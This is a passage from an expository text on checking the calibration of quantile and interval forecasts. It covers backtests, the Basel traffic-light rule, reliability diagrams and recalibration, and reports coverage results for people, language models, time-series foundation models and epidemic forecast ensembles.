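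Dependence over time is harder to judge. Arora and colleagues found that the waiting times of consecutive patients are correlated. This needn't make the misses dependent, because a forecaster can use the earlier waits to predict the later ones. But patients waited 87 minutes on average, so many of the earlier waits weren't yet known when the next patients registered. An emergency that delays everybody can push many patients' waits above their upper quantiles at once. Misses can therefore cluster within a day, and although the hospital's records cover 334,635 of these less urgent patients, the evaluation year has only 365 days.

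Forecasts for several days ahead have the same problem even if the forecaster makes no mistakes. If a competitor closes without warning, all the forecasts already issued for the coming week are too low. One remedy is to estimate the standard error by resampling the record in blocks, such as whole weeks, so that dependent cases stay together.

### Testing the number and timing of misses

Banks have checked coverage in this way since the 1990s. A bank's one-day value at risk at the 99 percent level is the loss it should exceed on one trading day in 100. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed a test of whether the number of misses fits the stated rate. For x misses in n days, an observed miss rate r = x/n and a stated rate p, the statistic is

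2 × [x × ln(r/p) + (n − x) × ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))].

The likelihood ratio test compares the probability of the record of hits and misses under two coverage rates, the observed one and the stated one. The statistic is zero if the two rates are equal and grows as they move apart. In large samples, it exceeds 3.84 only 5 percent of the time if the stated rate is correct, so a higher value counts as a rejection of that rate.

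Suppose a bank has four misses in 250 days, a rate of 1.6 percent. The statistic is 2 × [4 × ln 1.6 + 246 × ln(0.984/0.99)] = 0.77. An accurate model would produce a value at least this high about 38 percent of the time, so the bank passes.

But the four misses could have come on four consecutive days. Christoffersen (1998) argued in *Evaluating interval forecasts* that most evaluations looked only at overall coverage and ignored changes in volatility. If a forecast uses all the available information, yesterday's miss shouldn't help to predict today's. His test for clustering sorts each day by whether the previous day was a miss. The bank's 250 days give 249 pairs of consecutive days.

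| Previous day | Miss today | No miss today | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| No miss | 1 | 244 | 0.4% |

The statistic compares two separate miss rates, 3/4 and 1/245, with a single rate of 4/249 for all days:

2 × [3 × ln(3/4) + ln(1/4) + ln(1/245) + 244 × ln(244/245) − 4 × ln(4/249) − 245 × ln(245/249)] = 23.5.

The 5 percent threshold is again 3.84, so the test clearly rejects independence. Adding Kupiec's statistic gives a joint test of the number and timing of misses. Its value here is 24.3, against a threshold of 5.99. The bank's model had the right number of misses but reacted too slowly when markets became turbulent. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, suggests that four misses in a row may be a worse sign than eight spread evenly over the period, because consecutive losses leave a bank no time to recover.

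Passing these tests is only modest evidence of accuracy. Campbell cites Kupiec's calculation for a bank that reports its 97 percent value at risk as its 99 percent value at risk. With a year of data and a threshold of eight misses, the test detects the misreporting only 65 percent of the time. If returns are normally distributed, the bank would hold about 20 percent too little capital. Waiting for a second year of data raises the supervisor's chance of detection to roughly 90 percent.

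Models that react too slowly are also hard to detect. Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, simulated 250-day records in which volatility changed from day to day. One model he tested ignored the changes and used a normal distribution with the correct long-run variance. Kupiec's test rejected this model in 21 percent of the simulations and the joint test rejected it in 25 percent, compared with 5 percent for an accurate model. The timing of misses adds little information when a typical record contains only two or three misses.

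The thresholds are unreliable with so few misses. If a bank has no misses in 250 days, r is zero, and Campbell points out that Kupiec's statistic is then undefined because it contains the logarithm of zero. Setting the first term to zero gives 5.0, which would be high enough to reject the model as too cautious, although an accurate model has no misses in 8 percent of such periods. Calculating the exact binomial probability is safer when there are few misses.

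Christoffersen's test also compares each day only with the day before. If all the shop's misses fell on Saturdays, no miss would come the day after another, and the test would find no clustering. Clements and Taylor (2003), in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, show that the test is unsuitable when volatility rises and falls on a regular schedule, and consider a regression-based test instead. The shop could regress its misses on the day of the week to reveal the pattern.

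### The Basel traffic-light rule

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, uses a simpler rule. Under its *Internal models approach*, a bank counts how many of the past 250 trading days had losses above its one-day 99 percent value at risk. Up to four such days put the bank in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone, and ten or more in the red zone.

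The zone affects how much capital the bank must hold. The multiplier on its modelled capital requirement is 1.50 in the green zone. It rises from 1.70 at five misses to 1.92 at nine, and is 2.00 in the red zone, where the supervisor can also forbid the model. Five misses in 250 days imply 98 percent coverage. In a normal distribution, the 99th percentile is about 13 percent further from the mean than the 98th, which matches the percentage increase in the multiplier from 1.50 to 1.70.

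Two details of the count are useful outside banking. A day without a forecast counts as a miss, so a bank can't improve its record by leaving out difficult days. Traders also keep buying and selling after the bank has calculated its risk. The bank must therefore count misses once with its actual results and once with the results it would have had if its holdings had stayed the same, and the higher count decides the zone.

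The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* starts the amber zone at the number of misses where the cumulative probability for an accurate model first reaches 95 percent, and the red zone where it first reaches 99.99 percent. It also gives the binomial probabilities for less accurate models, which imply the following chances of landing in each zone.

| True coverage | Green (0 to 4 misses) | Amber (5 to 9) | Red (10 or more) |
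|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model that misses twice as often as it should falls in the green zone 44 percent of the time. Starting the amber zone at three misses would reduce that to 12 percent, but also put 46 percent of accurate models in amber. No single cutoff keeps both errors low, which is why the Committee uses three zones. When a model falls in the amber zone, the supervisor can ask for more information about it before acting.

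Individual trading desks face a looser limit. A desk loses the right to use its own model if, in a year, it has more than 12 misses at the 99 percent level or more than 30 at the 97.5 percent level. According to the Committee's probabilities, a desk whose true coverage is 96 percent instead of 99 would stay within the 12-miss limit in about four years out of five.

The rule ignores timing, so the bank with four misses in a row is in the green zone. In its *Application guidance*, the Basel Committee names independence between days as the main assumption behind counting and accepts that the count has limited statistical power. It prefers an imperfect rule to leaving the matter entirely to a supervisor's judgement.

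### Biases that cancel

A forecaster can have correct coverage at every level and still issue a wrong forecast every day. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery invented the standard example, the "unfocused forecaster". Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) use it in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* to distinguish average calibration from autocalibration.

Suppose tomorrow's temperature has a normal distribution with a mean of 15°C and a standard deviation of 1°C. The forecaster knows this, but she tosses a coin and issues an equal mixture of the correct distribution and one centred on 16°C if it lands heads or 14°C if it lands tails. Her median is 15.5°C on heads and 14.5°C on tails, while the correct median is 15°C. The table shows how often the temperature is at or below each of her quantiles.

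| Level | After heads | After tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 39.7% | 10.3% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 30.9% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 89.7% | 60.3% | 75% |
| 0.975 | 99.6% | 95.4% | 97.5% |

Averaged over heads and tails, the probability that the temperature is at or below her quantile at level τ is exactly τ. Let Φ be the standard normal distribution function, and let her quantile after heads be 15 + z °C. That quantile comes from the equal mixture, so ½Φ(z) + ½Φ(z − 1) = τ. The tails forecast has the same shape but lies one degree lower, so its quantile is 15 + (z − 1) °C. The temperature is at or below the two quantiles with probabilities Φ(z) and Φ(z − 1), which average to τ.

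The error is even harder to detect from her central intervals. The 50% interval covers 50 percent of outcomes both after heads (89.7 − 39.7) and after tails (60.3 − 10.3), so a checker who knew the result of each toss but counted only interval coverage would still find nothing wrong.

Conditional calibration is stricter because it requires correct coverage among the cases where the forecaster stated a particular value, as well as on average. A forecaster who overestimates demand in good weather and underestimates it in bad weather can fail this requirement even though her average coverage looks perfect. Following her forecasts leads to too much stock on good days and too little on bad ones.

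### Quantile reliability diagrams

A checker usually can't observe the cause of the bias, but she can check calibration at each value of the forecast. Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, define a quantile reliability diagram that does this. It plots the stated quantile, in units of the outcome, on the horizontal axis and the quantile, at the same level, of the outcomes that followed that forecast on the vertical axis. If the forecaster is conditionally calibrated, the curve lies on the diagonal.

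For the unfocused forecaster, the curve is too flat. Suppose the correct mean varies from day to day around 15°C, with a standard deviation of 1°C. When she states a median of 17°C, the coin is more likely to have landed heads, because unusually high forecasts often come from the upward bias. The median of the actual temperatures on those days is about 16.6°C. When she states 13°C, the actual median is about 13.4°C. Her forecasts are too extreme in both directions, which a plot of average coverage would not show.

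To draw the diagram for the shop's 0.75 quantile, the manager could sort 400 days by that forecast and divide them into four groups of 100.

| Average stated 0.75 quantile | 0.75 quantile of actual demand |
|---|---|
| 92 | 99 |
| 98 | 97 |
| 112 | 113 |
| 145 | 136 |

The forecasts are too low on quiet days and too high on busy ones. The dip from 99 to 97 is probably noise, since demand should be higher when the forecast is higher. Gneiting and Resin remove such dips by isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls. The algorithm starts with one group for each distinct forecast value. Whenever a group's quantile is lower than the previous group's, the algorithm merges the two and recalculates the quantile. Here it would merge the first two groups and give both a value of about 98. Because the algorithm chooses the groups, the diagram doesn't depend on any choice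 of groups by the manager.

The method needs a lot of data to check extreme quantiles. In a group of 100 days with similar forecasts, about 25 should have outcomes above the 0.75 quantile, but only about two in five such groups would include even one day above the 0.995 quantile.

A good diagram at every level doesn't prove that the whole distribution is right. Gneiting and Resin construct a forecaster who alternates at random between two distributions and is conditionally calibrated at every quantile, but is not autocalibrated. Autocalibration does imply conditional calibration at every level. The diagram also can't show what information the forecaster ignored. If she states the same nine quantiles every day, the diagram is a single point on the diagonal. Finding that fault requires splitting the record by something else, such as the day of the week.

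### Testing several levels and horizons together

Checking nine quantiles at ten horizons means 90 tests. At the usual 5 percent threshold, a calibrated forecaster would fail four or five of them on average. Fosten, Gutknecht and Pohle (2023), in *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality*, replace them with one test. For each level and horizon, they use quantile regression to fit a line to the outcomes:

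quantile of the outcome = a + b × stated quantile.

If the forecaster is conditionally calibrated, a is 0 and b is 1 at every level and horizon. The test statistic is the sum of all squared deviations from these values, multiplied by the number of forecast dates. Resampling blocks of consecutive dates, with each date's forecasts and outcomes kept together, shows how large the statistic could be by chance.

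The test was applied to forecasts of daily returns on the S&P 500 share index. The forecasts came from GARCH, a standard model in which volatility depends on recent returns, and covered three quantiles (0.01, 0.025 and 0.05) at horizons from one to ten trading days. Over 2,625 days, the total was 9,834, above the 5 percent threshold of 6,570. The p-value was 0.01, which is strong evidence against calibration. Some of the separate tests had found no strong evidence against calibration, so a bank that checked only one level and horizon might have missed the problem.

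Every fitted line had a slope below 1 and a negative intercept. With a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.5, for example, a stated quantile of −1 percent should have been −1.3 percent, and one of −5 percent should have been −4.5 percent. The model therefore understated risk in calm markets and overstated it in turbulent ones, the same pattern as in the shop's diagram.

The 0.01 quantile contributed 4,701 to the total and the 0.05 quantile contributed 1,903. Longer horizons also contributed more than shorter ones. Fosten and colleagues conclude that calibration is worse at the outer levels and longer horizons. This may be right, but part of the difference may be noise, because lines for extreme quantiles are harder to estimate and they don't divide the deviations by their sampling errors.

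They also tested growth-at-risk regressions on four monthly American series, at three levels and 12 horizons. The joint p-value was 0.07. Taken separately, the forecasts of core consumer prices clearly failed, while those of industrial production and employment passed. A second version of the test adds other variables to the line to detect information the forecaster should have used. Adding the other three series didn't change these results. The evaluation covered only 216 months, so passing is weaker evidence than it would be with thousands of daily returns.

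### Counts and zeros

All these checks are harder when outcomes are small whole numbers. Suppose a product sells nothing on 60 percent of days, one unit on 22 percent, two on 10 percent, three on 5 percent, four on 2 percent and five on 1 percent. A forecaster who knows these probabilities would state the following intervals.

| Interval | Correct ends | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 to 1 | 82% |
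| 67% | 0 to 2 | 92% |
| 95% | 0 to 4 | 99% |

The forecaster looks far too cautious, but no other whole numbers would be correct quantiles. Even a 50% interval containing only zero would cover 60 percent of outcomes. Most series in the M5 competition were of this kind, so simply comparing coverage with nominal levels would have penalized accurate forecasters.

The first remedy replaces the single target with two conditions. For a correct quantile at level τ, at least a share τ of outcomes should be at or below it, and at most a share τ should be strictly below it. The product's 0.75 quantile is 1. Sales are at or below 1 on 82 percent of days and below 1 on 60 percent, and 75 percent lies between the two, so the quantile passes. With a real record, the checker has to allow for sampling error in both conditions.

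These conditions are easy to satisfy when zeros are common. Zero is the correct median whether the product sells nothing on 60 percent of days or on 90 percent, so a median forecast of zero passes the check in both cases. The forecaster should therefore also state the probability of zero sales, and the checker can compare it with the observed frequency.

A more precise check is possible if the forecaster states the probability of every count. Gneiting and Resin use the randomised probability integral transform, which turns each outcome into a number between 0 and 1. On a day without sales, the checker draws a random number between 0 and 0.60, the forecast probability of no sales. On a day with one sale, she draws it between 0.60 and 0.82, the forecast probability of at most one sale. Higher counts follow the same pattern. If the forecasts are calibrated, the numbers are spread evenly between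 0 and 1, so 75 percent of them are at or below 0.75.

The random draws add noise, so two people checking the same record will get slightly different results. Fractional counts avoid this. At level 0.75, each day without sales counts fully as below the quantile, each day with one sale counts as (0.75 − 0.60) / 0.22 = 0.68 of a day, and days with more sales don't count. The expected count per day is 0.60 + 0.68 × 0.22 = 0.75, which matches the level.

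A shop that has only the quantiles can instead ask for forecasts of weekly sales, or of sales for a whole group of similar products. Those distributions have smaller jumps, so coverage can come closer to the nominal level. But this tests a different forecast, so good coverage for weekly totals doesn't show that the daily quantiles are right.

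## How well stated intervals cover in practice

Most forecasters with a long enough record of intervals turn out to be overconfident, meaning their intervals are too narrow. How overconfident they look depends partly on the interval's level. Suppose forecast errors are normal and every interval is only 60 percent as wide as it should be.

| Nominal level | Actual coverage | Shortfall, in points | Misses, compared with the stated rate |
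|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 19 | 1.4 times |
| 67% | 44% | 23 | 1.7 times |
| 95% | 76% | 19 | 4.8 times |
| 99% | 88% | 11 | 12 times |

Every row shows the same fault, but the 99% interval looks best in the third column and worst in the fourth. A fairer way to compare levels is to estimate each interval's relative width, which is its width as a share of the width that would give its stated coverage. In a normal distribution, 76 percent of outcomes lie within 1.18 standard deviations of the mean and 95 percent within 1.96. A 95% interval that covers 76 percent of outcomes therefore has a relative width of 1.18 / 1.96, or 60 percent. This is only a rough guide because real errors are rarely normal.

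### People

Alpert and Raiffa ran the classic experiment in the late 1960s and reported it in *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* (1982). They asked Harvard business students for five quantiles of quantities such as annual egg production in the United States. The outermost quantiles were at levels 0.01 and 0.99, so 2 percent of the true values should have fallen outside them, but more than 40 percent did. Another group gave the 0.001 and 0.999 quantiles, and about 40 percent of the true values still fell outside.

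Feedback helped later groups, but their intervals still contained the true value less often than stated. After they had seen their first results, their 98% intervals missed the true value 19 percent of the time, down from 34 percent, and their 50% intervals contained it 44 percent of the time, up from 34 percent.

Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, found that people were most overconfident when they stated a range in one step. They did better when they gave the low and high ends as separate answers, and better still when they also gave a median. One possible reason is that each question makes people search their memory again, and a question about the low end brings up reasons why the value might be low. The results are evidence against anchoring, in which people start from a best guess and don't move far enough away from it, as the main cause of overconfidence.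 If it were, asking for a best guess as well should have made the intervals worse.

Soll and Klayman also showed that inconsistent widths can reduce coverage even if the average width is right. Suppose someone's 80% intervals are half the correct width on half of the questions and 1.5 times the correct width on the rest. If errors are normally distributed, the intervals cover 48% of the true values in the first group and 95% in the second, for an average of 71%. In their experiments, however, the main cause of low coverage was that the intervals were too narrow on average, in some cases only 40% as wide as people's knowledge justified.

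General-knowledge questions may be a poor test of experts, who usually forecast quantities they know well. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) used a quarterly survey of American financial executives, who gave a low and a high value for the stock market's return over the next year, with a 10 percent chance of a return beyond each. Over ten years and more than 13,300 forecasts, these 80% intervals contained the actual return only 36 percent of the time, which implies a relative width of about 37 percent. The survey used the better question format, asking for the two ends separately, but this was not enough to prevent overconfidence.

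The executives lowered the bottom of their intervals when markets were uncertain, but their coverage was also worst at those times. Executives who were overconfident about the market tended to be overconfident about their own firms too. The figure of 36 percent is less precise than the number of forecasts suggests, because everyone in the same survey was predicting the same return. Ten years of quarterly surveys contain only about 40 outcomes, and the periods they cover overlap. Even so, chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large shortfall.

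### Language models

In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 large language models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions, such as the size of the silver supply deficit in 2025. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, and the test included only models whose training data ended before September 2025. In the main test, the models could search a fixed collection of about 320,000 news articles before answering.

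None of the 11 models reached 90 percent coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest at 79.1 percent, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4 and GPT-5.4 at 75.3. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest at 61.5 percent. These figures imply relative widths of about 76 percent for the best model and 53 percent for the worst. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is between 1 and 2 points, which is too small to explain the shortfalls, but the order of the leading models is less certain.

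Newer models have appeared since the benchmark's release in April 2026, so these figures describe an earlier generation. Qin and Andriushchenko found that coverage generally improved with each new generation of a company's models, though sometimes only slightly. GPT-5.4's coverage was only 0.7 percentage points higher than GPT-5.1's 74.6 percent, and its intervals had a worse overall score.

Most models' intervals contained more than 80 percent of true answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65 percent of those above 100,000. Part of this decline may come from grouping questions by their true answers, since unexpectedly large answers are more likely to lie above their intervals. Coverage also fell from about 86 percent when a model searched once to 65 percent when it searched five times. Qin and Andriushchenko attribute this to models searching more on harder questions rather than to the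 searches themselves.

In a separate test with background information but no search tool, they varied how much reasoning the models did before answering.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not available | 65.0% |

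More reasoning clearly helped Opus 4.5, but it didn't bring any model close to 90 percent.

Three of the models also gave 80% and 95% intervals. At every level, the intervals contained fewer outcomes than stated, and the shortfall grew as the level rose. If the errors had been normal and every interval 60 percent of the correct width, the shortfall would instead have shrunk from 24 points at 80% to 19 at 95%. The models widened their intervals at higher levels, but by too little to allow for their largest errors.

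Coverage fell when the prompt asked for an interval without saying how likely it should be to contain the answer. GPT-5.4's coverage dropped from 75.3 to 68.2 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 73.6 to 67.0 percent. It is therefore better to state the level, though the model may still not achieve it.

### Time series foundation models

Models trained specifically to forecast time series do better. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared five foundation models with two older methods on six datasets, including product sales, blood glucose and reported crime. They calculated the absolute difference between each quantile's nominal level and the share of outcomes at or below the forecast quantile, then averaged it over the nine quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9.

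On five of the datasets, the foundation models' average errors ranged from 1.2 to 7.7 percentage points, and most were 5 points or less. On the sixth, monthly counts of American patents, their errors were 15 to 26 points. The older methods were generally worse. ARIMA, a standard statistical model, had errors of 13 to 25 points, mostly because its intervals were too wide. Its 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% intervals for heart rate should have covered 50% of outcomes on average but covered 91%.

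Except on the patents data, the foundation models' intervals were not consistently too narrow or too wide. Adler and colleagues suggest this is because these models are trained with the pinball loss, which directly rewards good quantiles, whereas the training of text and image models does not.

The exception was long-range forecasting. Some models can forecast only a limited number of steps at once, so to go further they feed their own forecasts back in as if they were data. All the models that did this became overconfident. Drawing many random paths from the forecast distribution reduced the problem, as did forecasting more steps at once.

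In November 2026, *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* extended the comparison to 14 models and 55 dataset configurations from GIFT-Eval. It reports three kinds of average error at the same nine levels. The pooled error compares coverage with the nominal level after combining all horizons. The per-horizon error compares them separately for each step ahead. The conditional error also measures whether coverage depends on the value of the forecast, as in a quantile reliability diagram. The table gives the errors for six of the models in percentage points.

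| Model | Pooled | Per horizon | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | 4.8 | 7.8 | 12.3 |
| TiRex | 5.0 | 8.0 | 11.6 |
| Chronos-2 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 12.3 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 7.4 | 10.1 | 12.5 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | 10.2 | 12.4 | 14.9 |
| Sundial | 14.7 | 16.8 | 19.6 |

Sundial's 80% interval covered only 40 percent of outcomes, about as bad as the financial executives' intervals.

For all 14 models, the per-horizon error was on average 40 percent larger than the pooled error, because errors at different horizons partly cancel when pooled. In an extreme case, Moirai-Small's forecasts of hourly traffic speeds in Seattle had a pooled error of only 0.8 points, but their coverage at particular hours was off by as much as 38 points. A traffic planner interested in one hour of the next day would face that larger error.

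Errors under different conditions can also cancel out in the average. When Moirai-Small predicted high air pollution, 27 percent of outcomes fell below its 0.1 quantile instead of 10 percent. Across several models and datasets, high forecasts tended to be too high and low forecasts too low. The conditional column overstates this problem, however, because even a calibrated forecast appears to have some conditional error in a limited sample. For TiRex, about half of the increase from the per-horizon to the conditional error is this sampling noise.

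The two studies' results are more similar than their conclusions suggest. Adler and colleagues call the models well calibrated based on pooled errors, which are also about 5 points for TiRex and Chronos-Bolt in the later study. The later study is less favourable mainly because it breaks down the pooled figures and includes weaker models, such as Sundial.

It also tests more extreme quantiles for four models, on 42 of the configurations. The table gives per-horizon errors in percentage points.

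| Level | Moirai-Base | Chronos-2 | Chronos-T5-Small | Sundial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 13.3 | 15.4 |
| 0.05 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| 0.10 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 14.3 | 20.2 |
| 0.90 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 10.4 | 19.3 |
| 0.95 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 9.2 | 18.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 6.6 | 12.8 |

Moirai-Base and Chronos-2 appear to improve towards the tails, but the stated probabilities there are also smaller. Moirai-Base's error is about half the stated probability at level 0.1 and equal to it at 0.01. Some of the error at 0.01 is probably noise, since even a perfectly calibrated model would show an average error of about 1.2 points on a dataset with only 50 forecasts per horizon. Noise can't explain the results for Chronos-T5 and Sundial. Sundial's errors imply that its 98% interval missed about 30% of outcomes.

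### Isotonic recalibration

Recalibration uses a forecaster's past hits and misses to correct the probabilities attached to new forecasts. The isotonic version fits a curve that never falls and maps the nominal level to the observed share of outcomes.

In the shop's 400-day record, for example, demand was at or below the forecast 0.75 quantile on 67 percent of days and at or below the forecast 0.835 quantile on 77.5 percent. The method therefore relabels these forecasts as the 0.67 and 0.775 quantiles, without changing the forecasting model. If tomorrow's values for them are 108 and 118 units, linear interpolation puts the corrected 0.75 quantile at about 116 units, because 0.75 is 76 percent of the way from 0.67 to 0.775.

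The November 2026 study fitted the curve on the earliest 20 percent of each dataset's forecasts and tested it on the rest. In one case, recalibration raised the coverage of Chronos-2's 90% intervals for daily traffic in Seattle from 77 to 91 percent. Across all models, it cut the pooled error by 37 percent, the per-horizon error by 19 percent and the conditional error by 15 percent. It helped the worst models most, cutting the pooled error by more than half for Chronos-T5, Sundial and TimesFM, and by between 9 and 24 percent for the Moirai and Chronos-Bolt models.

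Calibrating on forecasts chosen at random from the whole period cut pooled error by 67 percent. This suggests that much of the remaining error comes from changes over time, which a forecaster working only with past data can't avoid.

The smaller gains in the other two errors have a different cause. Suppose the shop's 0.75 quantile covers 85 percent of outcomes one day ahead and 65 percent a week ahead. The pooled coverage is 75 percent, so the recalibration curve does not change the quantile. A lower quantile would improve the one-day forecasts but worsen the week-ahead ones, and a higher quantile would do the reverse. The study proves that no single curve can reduce the average per-horizon error below half the original difference between the per-horizon and pooled errors. For the Seattle traffic speeds, recalibration raised the per-horizon error from 10.5 to 11.7 points.

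The same argument applies to errors that depend on the forecast's value. If the shop's 0.75 quantile is too low on quiet days and too high on busy ones, a single curve must move it in the same direction on both. The forecaster could fit a separate curve for each horizon or type of day, but each would be fitted to less data.

Calibrating extreme quantiles also requires data at those levels. A curve fitted only on levels 0.1 to 0.9 is flat outside that range, so it gives the 0.01 quantile the same corrected level as the 0.1 quantile. In a test on four models, this raised the pooled error at 0.01 from 7.7 points to 10.3. Fitting the curve on levels from 0.01 to 0.99 reduced the error to 1.9 points. Platt scaling is safer when data on the outer levels are missing, because its smooth two-parameter curve continues beyond the fitted levels. Its error at 0.01 was 3.9 points.

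### Epidemic forecasts

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts from many teams, in one format, before the outcomes were known. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) examined 28 models' forecasts, made one to four weeks ahead, of weekly deaths in the 50 states over 79 weeks.

Median coverage among the models was 41 percent for 50% intervals and 79 percent for 95% intervals. The worst model's intervals covered 9 and 31 percent of outcomes. The hub's ensemble, which combined all eligible forecasts, covered 53 and 90 percent, and was the only model within 5 points of the nominal level for both intervals. Even the ensemble tended to forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some waves, such as those in North Dakota and Florida, its 95% intervals covered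 less than 80 percent of outcomes.

New cases were harder to forecast than deaths, which usually follow cases by several weeks. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, found that no team's 50% intervals covered more than 36 percent of outcomes for the country, the states or the counties. Coverage of 95% intervals fell below 50 percent as cases grew in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves. In November 2020, the ensemble's coverage was below 50 percent even for forecasts one week ahead. After repeated failures of this kind, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021.

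The CDC's influenza project, FluSight, has a better recent record. About 30 teams forecast hospital admissions for the current week and the next three, and the official ensemble takes the median of their forecasts. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports the ensemble's coverage over three seasons.

| Season | States, 50% interval | States, 95% interval | National, 50% interval | National, 95% interval |
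|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 46.3% | 81.2% | 57.7% | 80.8% |
| 2023–24 | 50.7% | 92.1% | 44.2% | 90.7% |
| 2024–25 | 61.3% | 91.4% | 70.2% | 91.7% |

The national figures are imprecise because the first season contributed at most 56 overlapping forecasts. The state figures come from many more forecasts, but influenza often rises in many states at once, so the forecast errors are far from independent.

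In 2024–25, the ensemble's 50% intervals were too wide, while its 95% intervals were still too narrow. Frutos and colleagues also tested ensembles that gave more weight to teams with good recent scores. In every season, all the weighted ensembles had better 95% coverage for the states than the official ensemble. But no weighting method was consistently the most accurate overall, so they suggest that the simple median may remain the safer choice for now.

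Seasonal averages also hide weeks with low coverage. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports the weekly share of states and territories whose outcomes fell inside the ensemble's 95% intervals. In 2022–23, this share ranged from 29 to 100 percent for forecasts one week ahead and fell as low as 15 percent for forecasts four weeks ahead. Coverage was lowest in November 2022, during an unusually early influenza season. Hospitals most need reliable upper quantiles at such times.

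### American economic series

The results for economic data look more favourable. Caldara and colleagues checked the tails of their model's predictive distributions for 116 monthly series. For each of 60 measures of growth, they counted how often the outcome over 12 months fell below the 0.05 quantile. The 95% confidence interval around that frequency included 5 percent for 51 of the 60 measures. They checked the 0.95 quantile for inflation in the same way, and 17 of 24 series passed. Financial series did worse three months ahead, but 66 percent of them passed at 12 months.

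Whenever the frequency clearly differed from 5 percent, it was lower, so the model's risk estimates were too high. The errors of executives and language models were in the opposite direction.

Two features of the test make it easier to pass. Caldara and colleagues estimated the model on the same data they used to check coverage, so the model was fitted to the crises it was tested on. The forecasts also overlap, and from their start in 1976 they cover only about 47 separate years. If the model is calibrated, only two or three outcomes should fall beyond a 5 percent quantile in that time. With so few independent events, a series can pass even if its true miss rate is not close to 5 percent.

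### Inner and outer intervals compared

With coverage at two levels, we can check whether forecasters are worse at the outer one. The table gives the interval widths implied by the results above, as percentages of the correct width.

| Forecaster | Inner interval | Relative width | Outer interval | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students before feedback | 50% | 65% | 98% | 41% |
| Students after feedback | 50% | 86% | 98% | 56% |
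| COVID-19 deaths, median of 28 models | 50% | 80% | 95% | 64% |
| COVID-19 deaths, ensemble | 50% | 107% | 95% | 84% |
| Influenza in the states, 2022–23 | 50% | 91% | 95% | 67% |
| Influenza in the states, 2023–24 | 50% | 102% | 95% | 90% |
| Influenza in the states, 2024–25 | 50% | 128% | 95% | 88% |

The outer interval has the smaller relative width in every row, so misses increase with the level by more than they would if both intervals were too narrow by the same proportion. Sundial does not show this pattern. Its relative width is about 41 percent for the 80% interval and 45 percent for the 98% interval, so both are too narrow by nearly the same proportion.

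The common pattern has two likely explanations. Forecasters may give too little probability to extreme outcomes every time, or their intervals may be about right in ordinary weeks and much too narrow in a few turbulent ones. Those few weeks would have little effect on average coverage at 50% but a large effect at 95%. The weekly influenza results support the second explanation for epidemics. The students' answers fit the first, since asking for a more extreme quantile hardly changed their miss rate.

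The right fix for low coverage depends on its cause. If the outer intervals are always too narrow, a separate correction for each level will fix them. If the misses come from a few turbulent weeks, the same correction would make the intervals too wide in ordinary weeks and leave them too narrow when a wave begins. In that case, the forecaster needs information that signals the change early enough to widen the intervals.

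## Scoring all the quantiles together

A forecaster who knows nothing about demand can still have perfect coverage at every level. Suppose that every morning she draws a random number between 0 and 1, then sets each quantile whose level is above that number to 1,000 units and the rest to 0. The shop always sells something but never as many as 1,000 units, so demand is at or below her 0.75 quantile exactly when that quantile is 1,000, which happens on 75 percent of days. Coverage is also correct for the other eight quantiles and all four intervals. A quantile reliability diagram would reveal the problem with her forecasts, but it doesn't give a number for ranking her against other forecasters.

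A scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty that depends on the outcome, and the forecaster with the lowest average penalty ranks first. The rule is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating what they believe. The pinball loss is proper for a single quantile, because the true quantile has the lowest expected loss. Adding up the losses at nine levels therefore gives a proper score for all nine quantiles.

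The random forecaster does very badly on this score. At level τ, she states 0 with probability 1 − τ, which loses τ × y, and 1,000 with probability τ, which loses (1 − τ) × (1,000 − y). Her expected loss is 1,000 × τ × (1 − τ), whatever the demand. At level 0.75, that is 187.5. The forecaster who states 108 every day loses about 11 on average at that level, if her quantiles are right and probability is spread evenly between them.

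### What an improper rule rewards

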